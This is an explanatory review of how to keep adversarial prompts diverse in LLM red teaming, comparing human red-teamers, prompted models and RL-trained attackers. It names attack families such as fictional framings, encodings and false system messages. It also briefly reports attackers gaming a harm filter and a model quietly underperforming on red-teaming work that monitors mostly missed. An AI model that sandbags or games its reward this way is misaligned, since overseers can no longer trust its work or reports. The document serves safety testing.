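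Finally, people don't all need the same instructions. In the invented search example, four people who read the same page of twenty ideas list about 32 of them in total, but only about 17 are different. If each person got a different five and used them all, the group would cover all twenty with 20 entries, leaving time for a dozen ideas of their own. A red team can do the same by giving each person different categories or examples. Any fixation would then differ from person to person and should narrow the pooled set less. No experiment has tested this on adversarial prompts. The risk is that nobody looks beyond what was assigned, as happened when the Chinese team divided its work by keyword. Each person should therefore spend part of their time without an assigned category, preferably at the start, before they have seen what the others are working on.

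## Getting varied prompts from models

A language model can write thousands of adversarial prompts overnight, without the delays of group brainstorming, where people wait for each other to finish speaking. But models also repeat familiar ideas, much as people do after seeing an example. Ordinary training causes some of this repetition, and rewarding a red-teaming model only for successful attacks can make it worse. Different models may also produce similar ideas, so adding a second model may bring less variety than a team hopes.

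### Habits left by training

A model learns from text people have written, so it produces common ideas more readily than rare ones. Additional training to make the model helpful and safe seems to narrow its output further. Carichon and colleagues cite work by West and Potts (2025) in which base models, which are trained only to predict text, outperformed models with this additional training at randomness and creativity.

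In *IDEAFix*, Carichon and colleagues tested how far instructions can counter these habits. They wrote 81 briefs, such as designing an irrigation system or promoting diversity in a university, and made six more versions of each by adding an adjective. Five models from 2024 and 2025 responded to every version under 25 prompts. Two were plain requests for many varied solutions. Nineteen followed established creativity methods, including brainstorming, design thinking (which starts from users' needs) and TRIZ (a method for solving engineering problems). The researchers designed the other four for models, mostly to push them out of conventional categories.

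The table shows the two plain requests and, for each of four kinds of prompt, the version that produced the most original ideas. Originality is an idea's distance to the nearest idea from the plain requests, and diversity is its distance to the nearest other idea in the same list.

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Originality | Originality of the best five ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, first version | 24.2 | 0.468 | 0.586 | 0.433 |
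| Plain request, second version | 19.2 | 0.474 | 0.571 | 0.420 |
| Designed for models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.633 | 0.460 |
| Brainstorming | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.616 | 0.438 |
| TRIZ | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.597 | 0.465 |
| Design thinking | 14.1 | 0.477 | 0.557 | 0.455 |

The fairest comparison is between the first plain request and the prompt designed for models, because they produced lists of almost equal length. The prompt designed for models raised originality by 12% and diversity by 6%. TRIZ had the highest average originality, but its lists were short and its best five ideas were less original. Design thinking hardly helped.

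Carichon and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "wild" and "unconventional" caused most of the improvement, because short prompts containing them often beat long ones that led the model through a method step by step. They didn't test the words separately, but a red team loses nothing by adding a sentence that asks for ideas outside the usual categories. Models may even respond to such a request better than people do. The students who drew creatures kept imitating the examples after Smith and colleagues asked them to be different.

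Surprising adjectives in the brief also raised originality, but they made the ideas within each list more alike. Similarly, if a red team asked for attacks in an unusual setting, the prompts might all be unusual in the same way.

All five models produced less original and less varied ideas on eleven classic tasks from the research literature, such as finding uses for a brick, than on the briefs as a whole. Carichon and colleagues think the models were converging on solutions from their training data. The comparison is a little unfair, since the classic tasks had no adjectives and most of the other versions did. But if the explanation is right, models probably repeat themselves most on the best-known kinds of attack.

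### Similar ideas from different models

Using several models instead of one may add little variety to the prompts. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In their main example, the models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters. They concluded that changing how people use the models would not be enough, and that developers would have to change the training.

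Carichon and colleagues found the same kind of similarity. Their better prompts made individual ideas more original, but the five models' ideas remained similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They analysed the metaphors about time in several ways, including labelling what each one compared time to, and none of their analyses supported the claim of two clusters. They also object to the baseline, because Jiang and colleagues compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two people who list uses for a brick will write more similar texts than one person writing about a brick and another writing about an election, even if they share no ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the similarity comes from answering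 the same request, although some of it remains, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that prompting reliably raises diversity.

The objection about the baseline also applies to *IDEAFix*, because it collected no human responses to its briefs for comparison. Even while the dispute is unresolved, a red team can count the new categories that a second model adds to the first model's set. If it adds hardly any, the team would do better to try a different kind of generator than a third model.

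### When only success earns a reward

Many automated red-teaming tools train the attacker with reinforcement learning. Tava's three attackers, which were rewarded only for success, kept 61% to 63% of their original spread.

The calculation behind each update shows how this can happen. The attacker writes 16 attacks on the same harmful behaviour, and each gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then:

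Weight of an attack = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. The weights are the same whether the four successes use four different approaches or the same one. An original attack that narrowly fails counts against its approach as much as a dull attack that fails.

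The spread rose before it fell in two of the three runs. In the first, it reached 141% of its original value after one update and stayed above 100% for eight updates. In the second, it reached 166% after two updates. The third showed no real rise. A team that measured variety after two updates could easily have concluded that rewarding success increases it.

Tava's choice of when to stop may have exaggerated the final loss of diversity. Checks after 8 and 16 updates had not met the study's criterion for reduced diversity. Tava decided to end training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that spread at update 22 was clearly below 75% in all three runs. Spread also fluctuated, recovering in the first run from 66% to 83% within two updates, so stopping when spread is low may catch a temporary dip.

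The test panel was also small, with eight attacks on each of 26 harmful behaviours, and only 25 behaviours had enough valid attacks to compare. All three runs used the same panel, so their close agreement is weak evidence that the results would hold for other behaviours. Tava had set aside a larger test set but never used it.

The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. A program sorted the successful attacks into seven families. Across the three runs combined, attacks that ask for the content in another form, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% of successes in the first three updates to 16% in the last three, while hypothetical and fictional framings rose from 14% to 63%. The effective number of families, calculated as it was earlier for categories, fell from 2.9 to 2.3. At the end, one family accounted for 79% of the first run's successes, while the third run's were spread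 over four families. Yet the two runs had lost almost the same amount of embedding spread, which is another reason to count categories as well as measure distances.

To find the cause, a follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared an attacker whose target kept learning to refuse its attacks with one whose target never changed. After 12 updates, the attacker with the learning target had kept 89% of its spread, while the other had kept only 50%. A learning target therefore seems to delay the narrowing but doesn't prevent it. Each condition had only one run, and 89% may be unusually high, since the three earlier attackers, whose targets also learned, first fell below 75% between updates 10 and 12.

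An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded than if that neighbour had failed, even against the target that never changed. The most likely explanation is that the target is weaker against some kinds of attack and the reward pushes the attacker towards them. Confirming this would require changing the reward and seeing whether the narrowing stops, which Tava did not do.

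### Varied goals and a reward for difference

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that in 2024 automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Beutel and others, addressed this problem by splitting the work into two steps.

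In the first step, a language model lists many different goals for the attacker, or extracts them from an existing collection of harmful requests. The goals don't have to work as attacks, so this step can focus on variety. Each goal comes with a question for grading the target's answer, such as whether the answer gives instructions for a particular crime.

In the second step, the attacker writes a series of attacks on each goal and earns more for those that differ from its earlier attempts:

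Reward for difference = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

The goals already varied the topic, so Beutel and colleagues also tried removing the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, which made the reward for difference depend mainly on style. They multiplied this reward by the reward for success, so an attack had to do well on both. They also penalised long attacks, because adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make an attack look different.

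The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model long since replaced. Each trained version is an average of three runs.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, reward for any difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
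| Varied goals, reward for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Giving the attackers varied goals and rewarding differences in style restored much of the lost variety but lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points. The attackers also mostly ignored their goals, because half of the reward for success came from a general filter for harmful content and they learned to satisfy only that filter. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether answers met the specific goal, the success rate fell to 15% with varied goals and 3% with either reward for difference. A team that measured variety by counting the assigned goals would have greatly overestimated the variety of harms it tested.

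The problem did not arise in a second experiment, on prompt injections, where meeting the goal was the only test of success. Rewarding differences in style in that experiment raised stylistic diversity only from 0.56 to 0.62, well within the variation between runs.

Rewards for difference can also increase variety, not just prevent narrowing. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, successful attacks ended up more varied than an untrained model's attacks. However, the paper measured variety with the same embedding distance that it rewarded, and RL-Hammer showed that an attacker can raise that distance by adding irrelevant text.

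A stricter option is to give the extra reward only for new approaches. PIPETTE does this, which may explain why its attacks covered more approaches than RL-Hammer's. This option depends on correctly identifying new approaches. If a judge counts new wording as a new approach, the attacker will learn to reword old attacks.

### Filling a grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* defines difference by its grid of harm topics and attack styles. At each step, the training program picks a cell and asks the attacker for a prompt that belongs there. The attacker then earns:

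Reward = probability of the right topic × probability of the right style × harm score

If a prompt draws a very harmful answer (a score of 0.9) but has only a 10% chance of being in the requested style, it can earn at most 0.09. Four attackers divide the styles among them. A memory keeps the most harmful prompts found for each cell, so successes in one cell can't displace those in another.

The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method's prompts reached against three target models. The first two methods use no reward and train the attacker to imitate existing prompts, with or without information about which cell each prompt belongs to. GFlowNets is a training method meant to produce many kinds of rewarded prompt, not only the highest-scoring kind.

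| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no cell named | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Imitation, cell named | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Reward for harm only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Full grid method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Naming the cell accounts for roughly two fifths of the improvement from the first row to the last. This suggests a team without the money to train an attacker could get a good part of the benefit by asking an ordinary model for one cell at a time.

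The full grid method's advantage over GFlowNets comes almost entirely from filling more cells. Against Llama, the total harm score divided by the number of filled cells is about 0.69 for the grid method and 0.70 for GFlowNets, and the averages are also close for the other two targets.

An attacker trained on the grid also inherits the grid's gaps, because training doesn't reward it for finding approaches outside the eleven styles or a second idea in a cell it has already filled.

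### Making old attacks stop working

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) change the target instead of defining difference in advance, so an attack in effect counts as different if the target hasn't yet learned to refuse it. They noticed that attackers trained for variety, including with GFlowNets, still settled on the kinds of harm that were easiest to elicit. In one set of examples, every prompt was about finding out where somebody lives. So at regular intervals they trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far and reset the attacker to its original state. The old attacks then earned little reward, and the attacker had to find different ones.

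The researchers compared this method with plain GFlowNets by training a separate target on each method's attacks, then testing each target against the other method's attacks. The new method's attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the target trained on plain GFlowNets attacks, while plain GFlowNets attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on the new method's attacks. The new method needed only 6% more computation than plain GFlowNets.

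Tava's attackers came to write less varied prompts, although most of their targets also kept learning. Two likely reasons are that Tava never reset the attackers and that each round of retraining used at most 64 successful attacks. Yun and colleagues tested only small targets, and their method depends on how well the target generalises. If the target learns to refuse only certain wordings, the attacker can earn its reward again by rewording its prompts. The team must also keep the prompts from every round, because the final attacker may no longer be rewarded for writing the early kinds.

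### Writing as somebody else

A team can also ask a model to write as different people instead of rewarding it for variety. In its automated tests, *PersonaTeaming* added a persona to each rewrite by RainbowPlus, an existing tool that rewrites harmful requests to fit various topics and styles. Some personas were experts in a kind of manipulation and others were ordinary users. The researchers wrote four themselves and used them throughout a run. In other runs, a model invented a persona for each request and kept it if it seemed to suit the request at least as well as the current one.

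The table gives averages over six target models. The diversity score is one minus the overlap in single words.

| Persona | Attempts that succeeded | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
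| Invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Keeping one persona for a whole run lowered diversity in three of four cases, probably because the prompts kept repeating details about the same person. Inventing personas as needed raised both success and diversity; expert personas were better for success, and ordinary-user personas were better for diversity. The researchers suggest that a persona's motives help attacks succeed, while details of everyday life make them more varied. This is plausible, but the personas combined motives with everyday details, so the tests can't separate their effects.

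The main weakness is the diversity score, which can rise just because a yoga instructor and a political strategist use different words for the same approach. The researchers also acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical and fall well short of real people's experience. Sorting the prompts by approach would show whether personas add new ideas or mostly new vocabulary.

### What OpenAI and Google report

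*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. One stated aim was for it to produce different types of attack even for the same goal. The attacker trains against many defending models at once that are also learning, so that it doesn't come to depend on the quirks of one. The researchers also turned a wide range of ordinary tasks into attack scenarios, with different goals and places to plant the attack text.

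OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), says that increasingly robust defenders force the attacker to find stronger and more diverse attacks, but it gives no measure of diversity. Its best evidence is that an early version of the attacker discovered a new class of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since brought that below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The discovery is impressive, but one new class doesn't show how many others the attacker uses or neglects. Tava's follow-up only partly supports OpenAI's reasoning, because a single learning target delayed the narrowing but didn't stop it. Training against a population of targets may well work better.

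Google has published less on the subject. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a suite of adaptive attack techniques that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. Using several techniques should find attacks that any one of them would tend to miss, unless they all miss the same ones. Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's security team in April that nobody can simply solve prompt injection and move on (*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Two searches found no account from 2026 of how Google DeepMind keeps its automated attacks varied. Either company could make its methods much easier to judge, without revealing any prompts, by publishing how many categories of successful attack each new version of its attacker finds.

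## Comparing people with models

Whether people or models produce more kinds of attack depends heavily on how a team sets up the comparison. In the invented example, four people covered 13 categories with 40 prompts, and the model covered 7 with 200. The people seem to have done much better, but the model would have done better than the people on a different budget.

### Steps of a fair comparison

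1. Give both sides the same brief and the same target. Published exercises often differ in both. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people tend to be long and tied to a particular subject, and usually concern systems that people test by typing prompts into an ordinary interface. Instructions for models tend to ask for harm in general and cover a wider range of systems.
2. Fix the budget before anyone starts, in prompts, hours or money, and decide what it has to cover. Training an attacking model and labelling the prompts both cost something.
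3. Compare many people with many models. Four people bring four sets of knowledge and habits, but one model with one set of instructions brings only one. Four different models, or one model with four different instructions, would be a fairer match. Each should run several times, because Haase and colleagues found that the same model with the same instructions can score below the average person on one run of a creativity test and far above on another.
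4. Apply the same rules about relevance and duplicates to both sides, then compare samples of equal size by rarefaction. If the budget is in hours or money, report the results for the full sets too.
5. Mix the prompts together and hide their source from the labellers. Afterwards, ask the labellers to guess who wrote each prompt. If they guess well, the writing style gave the source away and may have influenced their labels.
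6. Judge rarity against a pool in which both sides have equal weight.
7. Check that both sides tried. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that this OpenAI model underperformed on safety work such as red teaming and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

Equal weight matters because an unbalanced pool can make a common idea look rare. Suppose the model never used the people's largest category, which has eight prompts. The category makes up 3.3% of all 240 prompts and would count as rare under a 5% threshold, although a fifth of the people's prompts belong to it. A balanced share corrects this:

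Balanced share = ½ × share of the people's prompts + ½ × share of the model's prompts

The category's balanced share is 10%, so it no longer counts as rare.

### How the budget changes the winner

Suppose each person in the example costs $50 an hour and writes ten prompts an hour, so each prompt costs $5, and the model's prompts cost one cent each. The table shows the average number of categories the people and the model would each cover on four budgets.

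| Budget for each side | People's prompts | People's categories | Model's prompts | Model's categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 40 prompts | 40 | 13 | 40 | 5.2 |
| $50 | 10 | 6.5 | 5,000 | At least 7 |
| $200 | 40 | 13 | 20,000 | At least 7, perhaps 15 |

The people win whenever both sides write the same number of prompts, and the model wins on a budget of $50. The result at $200 depends on how often the model would write prompts in the eight categories that only the people found, and its first 200 prompts are too few to tell. If each prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into each of those categories, 20,000 prompts will almost certainly cover all eight, and the model wins by 15 categories to 13. If the model never writes prompts of those kinds, it stays at about 7 categories and loses.

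The $200 also excludes labelling. At ten seconds a prompt, labelling 20,000 prompts takes about 56 hours and costs nearly $2,800. If the $200 has to cover labelling too, it buys about 1,340 prompts from the model or about 39 from people. Even with the 1 in 1,000 chance, the model and the people then cover almost the same number of categories, about 13 each.

A comparison with equal numbers of prompts shows whether people or models typically write more varied prompts. A comparison with equal budgets is more useful for deciding what to buy, as long as it includes every cost. A team should report both, since people can easily do better on one and models on the other.

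### Better ideas from one model, fewer from many

A model can produce better ideas than the average person even when a group of models produces fewer different ideas than a group of people. Suppose ten models are asked for uses for a brick, and all suggest grinding it up for pigment. Judges may rate every answer highly, but the group has produced only one idea. Ten people may give duller answers on average and still come up with six different uses.

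On creativity tests, models tend to beat the average person but rarely produce exceptional ideas. Haase and colleagues asked 14 models for alternative uses of common objects, scored the originality of the answers with a program and compared the scores with those of 151 people. The models' averages all fell between the 66th and 78th percentiles of the human scores. Only 3 of the models' 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached the level of the top 10% of people.

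Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, found a similar pattern with ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Its scores clustered around the average of 81 psychology students, whose scores spread much further in both directions. It was less original than the more creative students and more original than the less creative ones. The paper also lists eight earlier comparisons with contradictory results. Several had small samples, including one with just 20 students working in pairs. In three of the eight, at least some of the best people matched or beat the models.

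These studies compare individual performance, which doesn't show how much the models' ideas overlap. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) measured both. It gave 102 people and seven models from different developers three tests: listing uses for everyday objects, writing a chain of words in which each follows from the last, and naming ten unrelated words. To measure variety, it combined each participant's answers to a task into one text and averaged the embedding distances between pairs of texts.

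| Test | Originality, people | Originality, models | Distance between people | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Word chain | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Unrelated words | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.665 |

People and models were about equally original, but the models' answers were much more alike. Both can be true because originality on the alternate uses task was scored as distance in meaning from the object. All seven models could give answers that were far in meaning from "book" but similar to one another. If originality had meant rarity in a balanced pool of answers, the models would probably have scored lower, because they would often have repeated one another.

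Wenger and Kenett also avoid the baseline problem in the hivemind work, because they compared people and models on identical tasks. The difference in group size matters little here, because an average distance between pairs doesn't automatically rise with the number of participants the way a count of categories does.

Format is a more serious worry, since texts with similar lengths or grammar can look alike. In their strictest check, Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses. The distance was then 0.850 between people and 0.708 between models, halving the gap from 0.28 to 0.14. They conclude that the models' similarity is in the substance of their answers. Much of it evidently is, but the smaller gap suggests that format contributed too, although the gap may also have shrunk because single words leave less room for ideas to differ.

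Using models from different developers made little difference. On a longer list of objects, the average distance was 0.445 between unrelated models and 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama. The test was too weak to rule out a moderate difference, but prompts from four companies' models may not be four times as varied as prompts from one company's.

Instructions helped more. Telling the models to be novel and bold, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between them from 0.459 to 0.576. This closed about 40% of the gap with people, which seems worth adding a few sentences to the prompt. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492, so the request for creativity may not explain the whole increase.

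The models in this study date from 2024, and the gap may have changed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied 25 measures to newer models and found that they say similar things in different words. From 2024 to 2026, each model's answers became more similar to one another, but different models didn't become more alike. For a red team, this suggests that running one model repeatedly may bring less variety than it used to, while adding a second model is about as useful as before. The paper compares models with other models, so it doesn't update the comparison with people. It also found that embeddings of whole answers only partly capture their content, which is a reason to treat the distances in the table as approximate.

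### People against automated attackers

Direct comparisons of people and models in red teaming have mostly measured success. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges at Crucible, a public practice site. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared entrants in a prompt-injection contest with a program that used a language model to repeatedly revise its attacks. OpenAI compared human red-teamers with GPT-Red, its trained attacker (SiliconANGLE, July 2026).

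| Comparison | People's success | Automated success | Share of what | Difference in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5% | Pairs of one user and one challenge | About 8 attempts per manual session, 472 per automated session |
| Nasr and colleagues, all entrants together | 100% | 69% | 29 scenarios | Up to about 500 people, one automated run of up to 800 queries |
| Nasr and colleagues, best individual | 75% | 69% | The same 29 scenarios | The person's effort varied by scenario |
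| GPT-Red, from SiliconANGLE | 13% | 84% | Test scenarios | Very large training cost for the model |

None of these percentages measures variety, and the differences in effort make even the success rates hard to compare.

In the Crucible data, "automated" means that a user ran a script, so a person still chose the attack. Mulla and colleagues also counted efforts that combined scripts with manual work as automated. These succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for scripts alone. Only about one user in twenty wrote scripts, and those users may well have been more skilled or determined than the rest.

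How the researchers classified sessions adds to the problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained program and language models to classify the rest. Someone who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure. The number of attempts alone could explain a large gap between automated and manual sessions. About 2% of all attempts succeeded, and at that rate eight attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, while 472 would almost always do so. The actual gap was much smaller, so each manual attempt may have been more likely to succeed, or the scripts may have faced harder challenges.

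Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should use their creativity to find promising attacks and then let scripts try variations. The advice is sensible, but their data give it only mixed support. They argue that scripts suit systematic exploration while people make intuitive leaps, but successful manual attempts were faster than scripts on the challenges they class as systematic exploration. Each challenge also has a single goal, such as extracting a hidden string, so a user who finds one attack that works has no reason to look for another. One script succeeded on its 614th request, and the published samples from that session are close variations on one idea.

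The contest that Nasr and colleagues describe has the opposite imbalance. They counted a scenario as a human success if any of the hundreds of entrants broke it, which raises the success rate just as counting any success in many tries does. The program ran only once per scenario. Its results vary a lot from run to run, so several runs might have raised its 69% success rate considerably.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One beat the program by about two scenarios, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that a more reliable test would have people make the same number of attempts at every scenario. They also looked briefly at the program's strategies, which included encodings, other languages and false system messages, and noticed nothing completely new. They didn't sort the two sides' attacks into categories, so the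 contest doesn't show whether people found approaches the program missed.

GPT-Red's lead of 84% to 13%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* also reports, is too large to dismiss. It suggests that automated attackers have improved greatly since the 2025 contest, though the contest used different scenarios and people. A company that attacks every new model can spread the very high cost of training GPT-Red over many tests, but a small team would have to count the full cost. People may still have something to add even when an automated attacker has a very high success rate.

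Hacking contests offer better evidence on that question, although the tasks are different. In Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, an agent outperformed 90% of the human participants at breaking into computer systems. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested AI agents on the same new challenges as human teams. The best agent would have placed second among the top ten human teams and cost $96.32 in model fees, and advanced agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' total running time. But the challenges that were hard for people were not always hard for the agents, and vice versa. If different things are hard for people and models in red teaming too, a weaker generator could still contribute categories that the stronger one lacks.

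A red team could test this with existing human-written attacks. Gray Swan collected more than 272,000 attacks by 464 people on 13 models in its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Researchers could run several automated attackers on the same scenarios, draw equal samples of human and automated attacks, and have labellers sort them into categories without knowing their source. They could then count the categories that only people or only programs had reached. Contest participants are a good comparison group because they attack real models and defences much as real adversaries would, as NIST, the US standards agency, points out.

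### When people work with a model

Many red teams will use people and models together, and here too each person's work can improve while the group's work becomes less varied. Wenger and Kenett describe a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people wrote stories with or without help from GPT-4. The stories written with help were more creative but also more similar to one another.

The user study in *PersonaTeaming* shows how such help might work in red teaming. Eleven people who test AI systems for a living spent ten minutes rewriting adversarial prompts by hand, then ten minutes using a tool that offered fixed risk categories and attack styles. In the last half hour, they described their own personas, and a model rewrote prompts from each persona's point of view. The participants could edit the results and ask for suggestions.

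Ten of the eleven participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves. Participants were less willing to make a request more harmful when writing as "I" than when writing as an invented character. One said that the first person felt too close. Fictional personas may therefore help a team reach topics its members would otherwise avoid, although nobody counted the topics to check this.

All the participants were surprised by some of the prompts the model made from their personas, and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. Several used the suggestions for ideas when they were stuck, without following them closely. One read a suggestion about a persona's technical skills and came up with a different pretext, based on urgency at work, which succeeded. The suggestions seem to have led participants to try a wider range of approaches, at least in their own view.

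Participants who made more edits to the model's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). *PersonaTeaming* concludes that editing is the more productive use of time. This is plausible, but writing personas also leaves less time for attacks, and each edit is another chance to succeed. With 11 people, the true correlation for edits could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94. The paper also seems inconsistent about one participant, who has no successes in this analysis but breaks the model in an example elsewhere. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results with personas.

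The researchers calculated diversity scores only for their fully automated runs, not for the prompts that each person produced with the model or for all eleven people's prompts together. The study therefore can't show whether suggestions make a whole team's prompts more or less varied.

Suggestions could increase the variety of each person's ideas while reducing variety across the group, as online search did for larger groups listing uses of an umbrella. Suppose suggestions raise each of the four people in the invented example to eight categories, seven of them the same for everyone. The group then covers at most 11 categories, compared with 13 when its members worked alone.

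People's impressions are a poor guide to whether this is happening. Lin (2026), in *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, had 32 design students work on the same brief twice, for an hour each time, once with AI tools for text and images and once without. The students felt the tools helped them think and come up with ideas. Three experts rated the AI-assisted work higher for how it framed the problem, but the unassisted work higher for innovation. Repeating the brief may have affected the second attempt, and the ratings don't measure how similar the students' designs were to one another. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a red-teaming tool by how inspired its users feel.

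A proper test would randomly assign red-teamers to work with or without suggestions for the same length of time. It would then pool the prompts of random groups of one, two, four and eight people from each condition and count the categories each group covered. Suggestions might well raise the count for one or two people but lower it for eight. A third condition could give each person suggestions from a different model or for different categories, to test whether suggestions can still help individuals without leading everyone to the same ideas.
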